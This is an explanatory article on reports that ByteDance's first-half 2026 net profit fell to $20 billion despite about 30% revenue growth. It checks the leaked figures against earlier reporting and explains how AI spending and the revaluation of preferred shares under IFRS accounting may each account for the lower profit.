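# ByteDance's reported fall in first-half 2026 profit to $20 billion, and the part AI spending played

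## What ByteDance is and what was reported in September 2026

ByteDance is a Beijing technology company that owns the video apps Douyin and TikTok. On 15 September 2026 the American technology news outlet The Information published *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. The article reported that the company's net profit for January to June had fallen slightly while its revenue had grown by about 30%. It linked the fall to spending on artificial intelligence and relied on three unnamed people. ByteDance publishes no accounts and did not comment.

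### The company and its businesses

Zhang Yiming founded ByteDance in 2012. According to the investment-research site Sacra, he had seen that smartphone users in China struggled to find what they wanted through search engines that were full of ads and poorly suited to small screens. His first success was Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines"), a news app. Liang Rubo is now chief executive and Shou Zi Chew runs TikTok, according to The Information's company profile.

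Douyin is the short-video app for mainland China, and TikTok is its counterpart for the rest of the world. In both, software picks the next video based on what the user has watched before. A columnist's commentary in Huxiu, *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026), describes the business as using algorithms to understand people and then selling their time to companies. By the columnist's figures, ByteDance's apps account for 40% of the time that people in China spend on the fifty largest apps, compared with 29% for those of its rival Tencent.

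In China, the company makes money from those hours in three main ways. Businesses pay to advertise between the videos. Merchants sell goods inside the app, often straight from a video or a live broadcast. Restaurants, hotels and other local businesses also sell vouchers and bookings there, which is known as local services. TMTPost's *抖音生活悄悄上万亿*, published in November 2026, describes Douyin's local-services arm as heading for transactions on the scale of a trillion yuan.

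Numbers like that one count what shoppers pay, not what ByteDance receives. The Shanghai news site Guancha, in *因加大AI投入，报道称字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), cites earlier press reports that TikTok Shop, the shopping service inside TikTok, had 400 million active customers in 2025 and sold goods worth nearly $100 billion. Most of that money also goes to the merchants, while ByteDance keeps commissions and whatever the merchants spend on advertising.

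The AI business is newer. ByteDance's AI assistant, Doubao, is among the most widely used AI apps in China, and the company builds the models behind it. It also makes Seedance, a model that generates video. Its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, sells models and computing services to other firms, according to ifeng's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). ByteDance therefore spends money on AI both to supply paying customers and to run its own apps.

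### Why the results come out through leaks

SCMP's *ByteDance asserts more power within China’s BAT tech grouping* notes that ByteDance has no duty to reveal its finances because it isn't listed on a stock exchange. But private companies do show figures to investors and lenders, and some of the people who see them talk to reporters.

The Information has reported similar ByteDance figures before. In 2023 it reported revenue of $29 billion for the second quarter, up 40%, and $54 billion for the half-year. TechNode's *ByteDance’s revenue in Q2 surpassed Tencent, narrowed gap to Alibaba and Meta* (2023) repeated those figures and added that growth came mainly from advertising and e-commerce and that about a fifth of revenue came from abroad. *TikTok Maintains Solid First-Half Revenue Growth Despite U.S. Ban Threat*, by Osawa and Yang in The Information, put international revenue for the first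 half of another year at about $17 billion, up more than 60%. Other outlets also have their own insiders, and Yicai's *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* (2026) relied on one in April 2026 for the 2025 result.

This record is good evidence that The Information can reach people who know the figures, but weaker evidence that the figures are right. When a listed company's figures leak, outsiders can check them within weeks against the published accounts, and a mistake embarrasses the reporter. ByteDance files nothing that would let outsiders check the 2023 figures or the new ones.

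### The terms, in a small bakery

The September report uses several accounting terms that a hypothetical bakery can illustrate. From January to June, the bakery sells $100,000 of bread, which is its *revenue*. It spends $80,000 on flour, wages, rent, interest and tax. The remaining $20,000 is its *net profit*, and dividing that by revenue gives a *net margin* of 20%. If the bakery sold $80,000 of bread in the first half of the previous year, its revenue grew by 25% *year on year*, meaning compared with the same period a year earlier. Bakeries and technology companies both prefer this comparison because sales vary by season. Compared with the previous July to December, the bakery's new revenue would look poor merely because the earlier months included Christmas.

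Now the bakery buys an oven for $50,000. Spending on long-lived equipment is called *capital expenditure*, and accountants spread its cost over the years the equipment is expected to last. If the oven is expected to last five years, they deduct $10,000 from each year's profit. This yearly charge is called *depreciation*. In the first six months, the bakery has spent $50,000 in cash, but its profit before tax is only $5,000 lower. A second baker's wages, by contrast, reduce profit in full in the months when she earns them.

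"AI spending" covers both long-lived assets (servers and data centres) and running costs (engineers' pay and electricity). The phrase alone is not enough to estimate how far profit should fall.

### What The Information reported

The free opening of The Information's subscription-only report gives the fall in profit to $20 billion and revenue growth of around 30%, and cites three people "with knowledge of the financial results". The rest has reached the wider public mostly through Chinese accounts. The fullest is Dong's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*. ITHome's earlier *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026) is shorter but useful for checking who said what. The two accounts attribute the main claims as follows.

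| Claim | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Net profit down by a single-digit percentage, to $20 billion | Three people with knowledge of the results |
| Revenue up about 30%, to $120 billion | The same three people, in Dong's account |
| More than 30% of revenue from overseas, most of it from TikTok | One person, in Dong's account |
| ByteDance hopes that interest in Seedance will bring its AI and cloud businesses more revenue | One person, in ITHome's account |
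| AI spending lowered the profit | The Information's headline; the accounts differ on whether the three people said it |

The profit figure comes from three people, but the overseas share comes from only one. That share was 25% in 2024 and about 30% in 2025, so "more than 30%" may mean a large rise over last year or hardly any. Douyin still brings in more than any other part of the group. ITHome attributes part of the revenue growth to strong advertising and e-commerce sales at TikTok outside China.

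Dong compares the $120 billion with the $117 billion that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took in over the same six months. Meta's figure was also up 30%. Meta's shares were worth about $1.7 trillion in September, while CapLight, a firm that tracks private trades in company shares, valued ByteDance at $630 billion.

The claim about AI matters most here and has the loosest sourcing. The Information wrote in its opening sentence that profit declined "as the Chinese tech giant ramped up its investments in AI", crediting the three people at the end. "As" can mean "because" or "while". If it means "because", people who had seen the results attributed the fall to AI spending. Otherwise, they supplied only the profit figure, and the reporters added the well-known fact that ByteDance was investing more in AI. The headline describes profit as "weighed down" by AI spending, which favours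 "because", but headlines don't attribute claims to sources.

Four retellings of the report did not clear this up, and each makes a different claim about AI spending. ITHome attributes the cause of the fall to what the three people said. Dong attributes only the figures to them, then calls AI spending the "core driver" of the fall without citing anyone. ifeng says the report linked the decline "mainly" to AI investment, while Guancha says the decline "highlights" the pressure that such investment puts on the company.

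None of the accounts gives the amount ByteDance spent on AI in the half-year, or how many dollars that spending took off profit. They do mention a recent bank loan of about $30 billion, which may help pay for AI, but the loan itself is not a cost of the period. Someone who had seen only a one-page summary of results would know the total profit but could only guess at what changed it.

### One report, many articles

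By the next morning, about a dozen articles appeared to agree on the story, but nearly all of them trace back to The Information.

The first Chinese versions came out within 33 minutes on the evening of 15 September. ITHome's is timestamped 20:37, followed by Wallstreetcn's news flash, *报道：字节跳动上半年营收同比增长30%，因加大AI投入上半年净利润下降* (2026), at 20:54, ifeng's article at 21:06 and Guancha's at 21:10. The flash and Guancha's article open with three identical sentences, although Guancha labels its article an exclusive. The next morning Lü (2026) published a short item, *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降*, in the business outlet Yicai. Its headline is the same as ifeng's and translates as "ByteDance's first-half 2026 net profit falls on increased AI investment". Unlike Guancha's headline, which included the words "reports say", this headline does not attribute the news to reports.

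The flash, Lü's item and the ifeng and Guancha articles all omit the $20 billion and $120 billion figures, which is another sign of a common text. A piece by the Shanghai outlet The Paper, reposted as Eastmoney's *字节跳动被曝上半年因AI投资致净利同比下滑 净利润率降至16.7%* (2026), omits them too. The Paper, ifeng and Guancha do give a net margin of about 16.7%, but this is 20 divided by 120, so it adds no new information. Guancha also gives earlier margins of 26% for 2023 and 21% for 2024, which come from previous reports in The Information.

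Neither The Paper nor Lü names The Information as the origin of the story. The Paper credits "foreign media" and Lü credits "market news". The Paper also cites a source of its own, who said in April that overseas revenue had grown by nearly 50% in 2025, and then says that the trend continued into 2026. A reader would naturally attribute both statements to that source, who vouched only for the 2025 growth. Guancha's article has almost the same sentence about 2026 and credits it to The Information.

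Some retellings added mistakes. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%* (2026) says ByteDance's revenue for all of 2025 exceeded Meta's $117 billion "in the same period", but $117 billion was Meta's revenue for the first six months of 2026. A Huxiu columnist, who credits the half-year figures to The Information in a footnote, estimates "roughly" that overseas revenue "may" have grown by more than 40%, but the summary at the top of the page drops both qualifiers. In English, TechNode's *ByteDance’s first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026) keeps "reportedly" and names its source.

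One possible exception is Prime's *WSJ* (2026), a 16 September item in which the Russian business-news agency cited the Wall Street Journal as reporting that ByteDance's half-year revenue had risen by more than 30% to $120 billion. Prime's item does not make clear whether the Journal had its own sources or was passing on The Information's figures. Independent reporting by the Journal would make the revenue figure considerably more reliable, but would do less to support the profit figure, since Prime's item leads with revenue.

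Guancha, ifeng, Wallstreetcn and Lü all note that ByteDance did not comment on the figures, and The Paper says it did not respond. This silence does not necessarily confirm the figures. Caixin Global's *ByteDance’s profit plunges 70% on aggressive AI spending* (2026) records that when reports of a 70% fall in 2025 profit appeared in April, Douyin's vice-president Li Liang publicly disputed what they implied about the business. But a fall of a few per cent is much less embarrassing, and the company may have seen nothing worth answering. It did not comment on The Information's 2023 figures either, at least at first.

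No confirmation, denial or third-quarter figure seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

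## Checking the reported figures against each other

Even without published accounts, outsiders can check whether the September figures agree with one another and with what reporters wrote about 2025. The revenue figures agree well. The profit figures are also consistent, and they imply a bigger change than a fall of a few per cent suggests. If ByteDance had kept as much of each dollar of revenue as it did a year earlier, it would have earned about $6 billion to $9 billion more. No outlet reported that amount. It is calculated from the reported figures, as is every result below that is not attributed to an outlet.

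### Revenue

If revenue grew by 30% to $120 billion, it was about $92.3 billion in the first half of 2025 ($120 billion ÷ 1.30). Reuters' *ByteDance surpasses Meta, plus Jensen Huang's fruitful trip in Beijing* (2025) put first-quarter revenue at over $43 billion. In August 2025 Hu, Zhu and Wu, also of Reuters, reported about $48 billion for the second quarter, up 25%. The two quarters add up to a little over $91 billion, within about 1.5% of $92.3 billion.

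Rounding is more than enough to explain the gap. "Around 30%" could mean 28%, which would make the earlier revenue $93.8 billion, or 32%, which would make it $90.9 billion. The Reuters quarterly figures are also imprecise. "Over $43 billion" presumably means less than $44 billion, and "about $48 billion" could be off by half a billion either way, so the half-year total could be anywhere from $90.5 billion to $92.5 billion.

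This is the best check on the September report because Reuters had its own sources and published a year earlier. It would have revealed a large error in revenue. If ByteDance's true revenue had been $110 billion, for example, growth on the Reuters figures would have been about 21%, which nobody who had seen the results would have described as 30%. The check covers only revenue because Reuters gave no profit for those quarters.

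Older figures are also consistent. Osawa and Yang reported revenue of about $73 billion for the first half of 2024, up more than 35%. Growth from that to $92.3 billion in the first half of 2025 is 26%, close to the 25% that Hu and colleagues gave for the second quarter of 2025.

Dong and ITHome, in their retellings, say that ByteDance is growing slightly faster than in the past two years. Its revenue did grow by about 29% in each of those years, to $155 billion in 2024 and about $200 billion in 2025. But subtracting first-half revenue from those totals leaves $82 billion for the second half of 2024 and about $108 billion for the second half of 2025, a rise of 31%. Growth therefore picked up during 2025 and then roughly held.

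The split between China and the rest of the world is harder to reconcile. Huxiu's columnist estimates that in the first half of 2026 revenue grew by less than 20% in China and perhaps by more than 40% overseas. The average of the two rates, weighted by revenue, has to be 30%. Assume that the overseas share of revenue in the first half of 2025 was between the 25% of 2024 and the 30% of 2025 as a whole. Even if revenue in China grew by 20%, overseas revenue would then have had to grow by 53% to 60%. If overseas revenue grew by only 40%, revenue in China must have grown by about 26%. The discrepancy doesn't affect the total, but it means that either TikTok grew much faster than "more than 40%" suggests or Douyin slowed less than the columnist thinks.

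Comparing the figures also reveals errors. Jiang reports in *TikTok owner ByteDance’s overseas sales jump in 2024 despite US hurdles* that Meta's 2024 revenue was $164.5 billion, which confirms that Hong Kong Economic Journal mistook a half-year figure of $117 billion for a full-year one. In the newsletter that gave the first-quarter figure, Reuters wrongly attributed ByteDance's 2024 revenue of $155 billion to TikTok alone. ByteDance's total overseas revenue that year was $39 billion.

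The yuan amounts in ITHome's article can't be used for comparisons over time, because ITHome converted all of them, including the 2025 totals, at the September 2026 exchange rate of about 6.73 yuan to the dollar. ByteDance earns most of its revenue in yuan, so if the yuan gained value between the two half-years, part of the 30% growth in dollar revenue came from the exchange rate. The exchange rate affects the net margin much less, because a stronger yuan raises the dollar value of both Chinese revenue and Chinese costs.

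### Profit and costs

The Information wrote that profit fell by "a single-digit percentage". If the fall was between 1% and 9.9%, a profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026 implies a profit of $20.2 billion to $22.2 billion in the first half of 2025. On revenue of $92.3 billion, the net margin in the first half of 2025 was therefore 22% to 24%, compared with 16.7% a year later.

ByteDance's costs, calculated here as revenue minus profit, include interest and tax and are reduced by any investment gains. They were $70–72 billion in the first half of 2025 and $100 billion in the first half of 2026, a rise of 39% to 43%, while revenue rose by 30%.

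Revenue rose by $27.7 billion and costs rose by $28 billion to $30 billion. Costs therefore rose by $1.01 to $1.08 for each additional dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2025, ByteDance spent 76 to 78 cents for each dollar of revenue.

If ByteDance's profit margin had not changed, profit would have grown by 30%, in line with revenue, to between $26.3 billion and $28.9 billion. The reported profit of $20 billion is about $6 billion to $9 billion less than that. The table shows how these results change with the size of the fall in profit.

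| | Profit fell 1% | Profit fell 5% | Profit fell 9.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net profit, first half of 2025 | $20.2 billion | $21.1 billion | $22.2 billion |
| Net margin, first half of 2025 | 21.9% | 22.8% | 24.0% |
| Rise in total costs | 39% | 40% | 43% |
| Profit in first half of 2026 at the old margin | $26.3 billion | $27.4 billion | $28.9 billion |
| Shortfall | $6.3 billion | $7.4 billion | $8.9 billion |

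The shortfall is a better measure than the fall in profit, because fast revenue growth can hide a large rise in costs. If a company's revenue grows by 30%, its profit margin can shrink by nearly a quarter, for example from 23% to 17.7%, before its profit falls.

ByteDance's costs also grew faster than its revenue in 2024. Profit grew by 6% to $33 billion that year, according to eNCA's *TikTok fuels ByteDance revenue as US ban looms*, while revenue grew by 29%. Costs must therefore have grown by about 37%, nearly as fast as in the first half of 2026. Profit still rose in 2024 because ByteDance started from a margin of 26%. In 2026 it started from a lower margin and its costs grew a little faster, which was enough to make profit fall slightly.

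Rounding matters less to the shortfall than one might expect, since the revenue total cancels out. If P is the new profit, g the growth in revenue and f the fall in profit, then:

shortfall = P × [(1 + g) ÷ (1 − f) − 1]

If P varies from $19.5 billion to $20.5 billion and g from 28% to 32%, the range widens only to between $5.7 billion and $9.5 billion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the phrase "single-digit". If the sources had said 5% instead, the same variation in P and g would give a range of $6.8 billion to $8.0 billion.

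The 16.7% margin is also approximate. It would be 16.3% if profit were $19.5 billion and 17.1% if profit were $20.5 billion, but no plausible rounding brings it near 22%.

The choice of baseline makes a bigger difference. The shortfall is only about $5 billion when measured against ByteDance's 21% margin for the whole of 2025. The year-on-year comparison is still better because it compares the same months. But it doesn't show what ByteDance would have earned without AI, since other costs may have grown too. The shortfall is also after tax, so the extra costs before tax were probably larger.

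### When the margin began to fall

ByteDance's net margin was the same in 2025 as in 2024. Eastmoney and ifeng leave out 2025, so their figures (26% for 2023, 21% for 2024 and 16.7% for the first half of 2026) suggest a steady fall of about five percentage points at a time. Dong and ITHome both give a 2025 profit of $42 billion on revenue of about $200 billion, which makes a margin of 21%.

The earlier margins are consistent with the reported figures. Bloomberg's *TikTok Drives ByteDance’s 29% Growth While China Business Slows* (2025), which cited people briefed on the numbers, gave revenue of $155 billion and a net profit of around $33 billion for 2024, a margin of 21%. The 2024 growth rates imply revenue of about $120 billion and a profit of about $31 billion for 2023, a margin of 26%. The 2025 totals also match the growth rates reported with them, since $155 billion plus 29% is $200 billion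 and $33 billion plus 27% is $42 billion.

Subtracting the first-half 2025 figures from the full-year figures gives the second half. Revenue was $200 billion minus $92.3 billion, or $107.7 billion. Profit was $42 billion minus $20.2 billion to $22.2 billion, or $19.8 billion to $21.8 billion. The margin was about 18% to 20%, already lower than in the first half of 2025.

| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Net margin |
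|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $120 billion (calculated) | about $31 billion (calculated) | 26% |
| 2024 | $155 billion | $33 billion | 21% |
| 2025 | $200 billion | $42 billion | 21% |
| First half of 2025 | $92 billion (calculated) | $20.2–22.2 billion (calculated) | 22–24% |
| Second half of 2025 | $108 billion (calculated) | $19.8–21.8 billion (calculated) | 18–20% |
| First half of 2026 | $120 billion | $20 billion | 16.7% |

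How much of the decline in profit margin came before 2026 depends on how far profit fell. If profit fell by 1%, the margin went from 21.9% to 20.2% and then to 16.7%, so about a third of the decline came before 2026. If profit fell by nearly 10%, the margin went from 24.0% to 18.4% and then to 16.7%, so about three-quarters of the decline came before 2026.

These second-half margins are the least reliable results here, because subtraction combines the rounding errors of every figure used. If profit fell by only 1% and all the rounding errors were in the same direction, the margin in the second half of 2025 could have been as high as in the first. The second half also includes the November shopping festivals and Christmas, so the two halves aren't directly comparable.

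A public statement by a company executive supports the timing, however. Li Liang, the Douyin vice-president who responded to the April reports, said the operating margin fell in the second half of 2025, according to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*. The operating margin excludes interest, tax and investment gains or losses, so it isn't the same measure, but it fell at the same time. Li blamed slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce as well as rising investment.

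When ByteDance's executives presented the 2024 results, they told some investors that the company would invest more in AI over the next few years and that this would lower margins, according to 心月 (2025), in *字节跳动2025年收入增长目标为20%,增速回落但海外收入扩张*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that ByteDance was aiming for revenue growth of about 20% in 2025. Revenue grew by 29% instead, which may be why the full-year margin held up despite the warning.

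The profit comparisons assume that the $42 billion for 2025 and the $20 billion for the first half of 2026 measure the same kind of profit. They may well, since both figures appear in retellings of the same article. But Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) reported a profit of about $40 billion for the first three quarters of 2025, which would leave about $2 billion for the fourth quarter if both outlets measured profit the same way.

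## Which net profit is meant

Press reports of ByteDance's 2025 profit range from about $9 billion to about $50 billion, probably largely because they define profit differently. Under one definition, a company's profit can fall sharply just because investors think the company has become more valuable. If the $20 billion reported for the first half of 2026 was measured that way, AI spending may have had little to do with the fall.

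### The conflicting figures for 2025

The lowest figure dates from 20 April 2026, when Yicai reported that net profit had fallen by more than 70%. Its one unnamed source blamed spending on computing power, infrastructure and research in the second half of the year. Yang's *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges*, in the business outlet Jiemian, reports the same fall and cause, also from one unnamed person. The revenue details match too, so the two outlets may have spoken to the same person.

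The Information's sources described a good year instead. In Dong's account of the September report, profit rose by 27% to $42 billion.

Bloomberg gives a still higher figure. In December 2025 it reported that ByteDance was on track for a profit of roughly $50 billion, having made about $40 billion in three quarters and already beaten its internal target. Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026), published in late May, again gave roughly $50 billion, but as profit already earned rather than a forecast. Sacra's company profile, *ByteDance*, also gives about $50 billion, but it repeats Bloomberg's three-quarter figure, so it is hardly a separate confirmation.

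| Outlet | Net profit for 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Yicai | about $9 billion (Yicai's estimate) | down more than 70% |
| The Information | $42 billion | up 27% |
| Bloomberg | roughly $50 billion | up about 50% (calculated from $33 billion) |

Bloomberg and The Information probably used different measures of profit. If they had used the same one, ByteDance would have earned only $2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. The September report implies a profit of $20.2 billion to $22.2 billion for the first half of that year, so ByteDance would also have had to earn $18 billion to $20 billion between July and September, nearly as much as in the previous six months. If third-quarter revenue was half of the second half's $108 billion, the net margin would have risen to between 33% and 37% in that quarter, then fallen to about 4% in the next.

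A huge one-off gain followed by a huge one-off cost could produce that pattern, but it's more likely that the two outlets' sources counted different things. The difference could be tax, since $50 billion less 16% tax is $42 billion, but Bloomberg used the term "net income" in December, which normally means profit after tax. It could also be the cost of employees' share options. Neither explanation fully fits, because both outlets gave the same figure for 2024, $33 billion.

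### Li Liang's reply

Li Liang, the Douyin Group vice-president, answered the April reports in a public post. He does not deny the 70% fall in either of the two English summaries of the post. According to The Standard, he wrote that the figure followed International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) and reflected changes in preferred-stock and option-related costs, as well as rising investment in new businesses. He wrote that both revenue and profit had grown if the changes in those costs were excluded. He added that the operating margin had fallen less steeply in the second half of 2025 than reported.

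Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026) reports Li as saying that the fall came "mainly" from preferred stock and options, while in The Standard's version he only lists them alongside investment. The difference matters less than it seems, because if profit grew once those costs were left out, they must have risen by more than IFRS profit fell. Investment in AI may have kept profit from growing faster, but on Li's account it can't explain why IFRS profit fell.

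Li has an obvious interest in that account. But Bloomberg had reported a record year four months before his post, and The Information's later figure also shows profit rising. The April articles are more of a warning about the September one. Yicai and Jiemian reported a fall in profit and blamed AI spending, and a ByteDance executive then attributed the fall largely to accounting. In September The Information reported a much smaller fall and gave a similar explanation, and nobody from ByteDance replied.

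### How a rising valuation lowers profit

Technology companies usually raise money by selling investors *preferred shares*. Unlike ordinary shareholders, these investors can often demand their money back in certain circumstances, or exchange their shares for ordinary ones on terms that may change. Under IFRS, the company may therefore have to record preferred shares as debt. Companies commonly record that debt at its current value, so any increase in that value reduces profit.

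Suppose an investor pays the bakery $20,000 for preferred shares that amount to a fifth of the business, which is then worth $100,000. A year later the business is worth $150,000. The investor's fifth is now worth $30,000, so the bakery's recorded debt has grown by $10,000. If the bakery earned $20,000 from bread that year, it reports a net profit of $10,000, even though its bread sales didn't fall and it paid the investor nothing. If the bakery's value had fallen, the same rule would have added to its profit.

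When a company lists on a stock exchange, its preferred shares normally turn into ordinary shares and the debt disappears. ByteDance has not listed.

Pandaily's *ByteDance Did Not Lose $84.9B in 2021 as Claimed* passes on an explanation from the Chinese outlet LatePost. If investors buy in when ByteDance is worth $10 billion and it later reaches $50 billion, they gain $40 billion on paper and ByteDance books a "loss" of $40 billion. The direction is right, but the example works only if those investors own the entire company. For a company with other owners, a simple approximation is:

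charge against profit = preferred shares' fraction of the company × rise in the company's value

If preferred shares were a fifth of a company whose value rose from $315 billion to $480 billion, the charge would be $33 billion (0.2 × $165 billion). ByteDance's buyback price in early 2025 implied the $315 billion valuation, but the one-fifth share and the $480 billion are assumptions. Such a charge would reduce a $42 billion profit to $9 billion, so a revaluation could in principle reconcile The Information's figure with the April reports.

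An employee stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price set in advance, and IFRS treats its value as part of the employee's pay. If a company expects to settle such awards in cash, it also has to revalue what it owes at each reporting date, so the cost rises with the share price. ByteDance regularly buys shares back from its staff, but it has not published how it accounts for their options. Leaving option costs out of profit is harder to justify than leaving out the revaluation of preferred shares, because staff would presumably want higher salaries if they received no options.

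### Xiaomi, Kuaishou and ByteDance's own 2021 loss

The phone maker Xiaomi, which listed in Hong Kong in 2018, shows how far these items can move profit. Its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2018* (2021) reports a loss of 43.9 billion yuan in 2017, after a charge of 54.1 billion yuan on its preferred shares. In 2018 the same line was a gain of 12.5 billion yuan, and Xiaomi reported a profit of 13.5 billion yuan.

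Xiaomi's operating profit fell by 90% in 2018, largely because of a one-off share award of 9.9 billion yuan. Its adjusted profit, which excludes items Xiaomi considers unrelated to operations, rose by 60%. A reporter who had only one of these figures could have written that Xiaomi's profit had fallen sharply or that it had risen sharply, depending on the figure.

Kuaishou, Douyin's main rival in short video, recorded an even larger charge before its listing. It lost 116.6 billion yuan in 2020 on revenue of 58.8 billion yuan, according to its *Announcement of the Results for the Year Ended December 31, 2020*. Of that loss, 106.8 billion yuan came from revaluing preferred shares, which the company attributed mainly to its higher valuation. Its adjusted loss was 7.9 billion yuan. According to Kuaishou's *Annual Report 2020*, the adjusted figure excludes share-based pay and changes in the value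 of preferred shares, which are close to the two items that Li Liang set aside. Share-based pay accounted for only about 1.8 billion yuan of the difference between the two losses.

| Company and year | Reported net result | Effect of preferred-share revaluation | Adjusted net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, 2017 | loss of 43.9 billion yuan | −54.1 billion yuan | profit of 5.4 billion yuan |
| Xiaomi, 2018 | profit of 13.5 billion yuan | +12.5 billion yuan | profit of 8.6 billion yuan |
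| Kuaishou, 2020 | loss of 116.6 billion yuan | −106.8 billion yuan | loss of 7.9 billion yuan |

ByteDance's own net and operating results have differed widely before. In 2021 it had a net loss of $84.9 billion but an operating loss of only $7.15 billion. Changes in the market value of convertible securities accounted for $75.6 billion of the net loss. In the first quarter of 2022 it made an operating profit and still reported a net loss of $4.7 billion. These figures come from a financial report that ByteDance sent to employees in August 2022. The Wall Street Journal obtained the report, and Fox Business carried the Journal's story in *TikTok parent ByteDance sees losses swell in push for growth*.

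The Fox Business article adds that an unrealized loss occurs when a security's market value drops, which is true for an investor who owns the security. But ByteDance had issued these securities and owed their value to others, so it had a paper loss when their value rose.

### How much of ByteDance the preferred shares make up

ByteDance has not published the fraction, but the 2021 loss gives a rough minimum. The $75.6 billion charge for 2021 was about 76% larger than the one for 2020, which must therefore have been about $43 billion, making a total of about $119 billion. TechNode (2023) gives ByteDance's peak valuation, reached in 2021, as $400 billion, so its value could have risen by no more than that over the two years. Preferred shares must then have made up at least about 30% of the company ($119 billion ÷ $400 billion). The true fraction was probably higher, because ByteDance was already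 worth a good deal in early 2020.

Pandaily reports that the 2021 charge *fell* by 76%, which would invalidate this estimate. But a 76% fall would mean the 2020 charge was $315 billion, far more than ByteDance's entire net loss of about $45 billion that year.

The minimum is based on the assumptions that ByteDance's accountants used a peak value of no more than $400 billion and that the convertible securities included only preferred shares. If either is wrong, the minimum is lower. The fraction may also have changed since 2021. In December 2023 ByteDance planned to offer investors $5 billion for their shares, but that was less than 2% of the company.

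The other half of the calculation is the rise in ByteDance's value. The company regularly offers to buy shares from employees and investors, at a price that implies a value for the whole business. That value rose from almost $225 billion in October 2023 to around $300 billion in November 2024, according to Fortune (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal. The Standard's *ByteDance to buy back US staff shares at US312b valuation* reports a value of $312 billion for the next offer, in March 2025. A Reuters article in Dawn gives the price of that offer as $189.90 a share and reports a planned increase to $200.41 for the autumn. ByteDance raised the price it uses for current employees' options to $229.50 in April 2026 and to $241.35 in September, according to *字节上调期权价格 涨幅约5%*, a news flash from Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

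| Date | Price per share | Implied value of ByteDance |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $160 | $268 billion |
| November 2024 | about $180 | $300 billion |
| March 2025 | $189.90 | $312–315 billion |
| August 2025 (announced) | $200.41 | over $330 billion |
| April 2026 | $229.50 | about $380 billion (calculated) |
| September 2026 | $241.35 | about $400 billion (calculated) |

These prices rose too slowly to explain the April reports. From November 2024 to August 2025, ByteDance's implied value grew by about $30 billion. If preferred shares made up 30% of the company, the resulting charge would have been about $9 billion. Cutting profit from $42 billion to below $10 billion would take more than $32 billion of charges. At the same 30% share and with no option costs, ByteDance's value would have had to rise by at least $107 billion during the year, to more than $400 billion.

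That is possible, because ByteDance sets the buyback price itself, while IFRS calls for the price that independent buyers would pay. The Standard's buyback article notes that by early 2025, three of ByteDance's large investors, SoftBank, Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, had each raised their valuation of the company to more than $400 billion, above the buyback price. Li's explanation therefore works if the valuation used in the accounts rose to a similar level during 2025, or if option costs were very large.

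If preferred shares made up 30% of the company, a rise in its value from $315 billion to $480 billion would have reduced profit by about $50 billion and pushed ByteDance into a loss. The April articles describe a smaller profit, so either the fraction was lower than 30% or the value in the accounts rose by less.

### Why $9 billion to $10 billion is a weak estimate

Yicai's source said profit fell by slightly more than 70%. Yicai applied that percentage to the $33 billion reported for 2024 and got about $9 billion. The South China Morning Post made a similar calculation and got about $10 billion, according to index.vn, which names The Information as the source of the $33 billion figure.

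The Information's 27% increase, from $33 billion to $42 billion, starts from the same number as the 70% fall. The 70% fall is in IFRS profit, so it has to be measured from IFRS profit in 2024. If the $33 billion leaves out preferred-share changes, it is the wrong starting point for that fall. If it includes them, The Information's 27% increase probably compares two kinds of profit.

The first possibility is more likely, and it would make the press estimates too high. ByteDance's value also rose in 2024, from $268 billion to $300 billion at buyback prices. If preferred shares made up 30% of the company, the charge for that year would have been about $10 billion, and IFRS profit would have been about $23 billion rather than $33 billion. A fall of more than 70% would then put 2025 profit below $7 billion, or below $8 billion if preferred shares made up 20%. Option costs would lower both results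 if the $33 billion excludes them as well.

### What the $20 billion probably measures

The opening of The Information's September report refers to "net profit" without naming an accounting standard. The best clue to which profit is meant is the $42 billion for 2025 that Dong and Hong Kong Economic Journal both give alongside the $20 billion. That figure almost certainly isn't IFRS profit. If it were, and IFRS profit had fallen by 70%, ByteDance would have earned $140 billion in 2024, nearly its entire revenue. Reporters who give a half-year figure alongside a full-year one usually mean the same kind of profit, and a careful source would have warned them if the two differed.

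Alternatively, the $42 billion may exclude changes in the value of preferred shares, while the $20 billion includes them. Since profit fell by only a single-digit percentage, IFRS profit for the first half of 2025 would then also have been more than $20 billion. But the April reports imply less than $10 billion for all of 2025, so ByteDance would have lost more than $10 billion in the second half. A jump in its valuation late in the year could have caused such a loss.

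The first half of 2026 fits that reading less well. Between the $200.41 offer and the April 2026 option price, ByteDance's implied value rose by about $48 billion. With preferred shares at 30%, that means a charge of about $14 billion. If ByteDance earned $20 billion after the charge, it earned about $34 billion before it, or 29% of revenue. Profit before the charge would then have grown by about a third, and the margin would be higher than in 2023, before the heavy AI spending began, so there would be no squeeze on profit for AI spending to explain.

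ifeng treats the 16.7% margin as a continuation of The Information's margins for 2023 and 2024, which also suggests a single measure. This is weak support, because journalists can easily put unlike numbers in one series.

Some doubt remains because figures that include the revaluation sometimes leak. The report ByteDance sent its employees in 2022 included the revaluation, and according to Li, so did the 70% figure. One of The Information's three sources could have seen a similar document. But unless all three used the same one, the reporters would have noticed that their numbers differed by billions of dollars.

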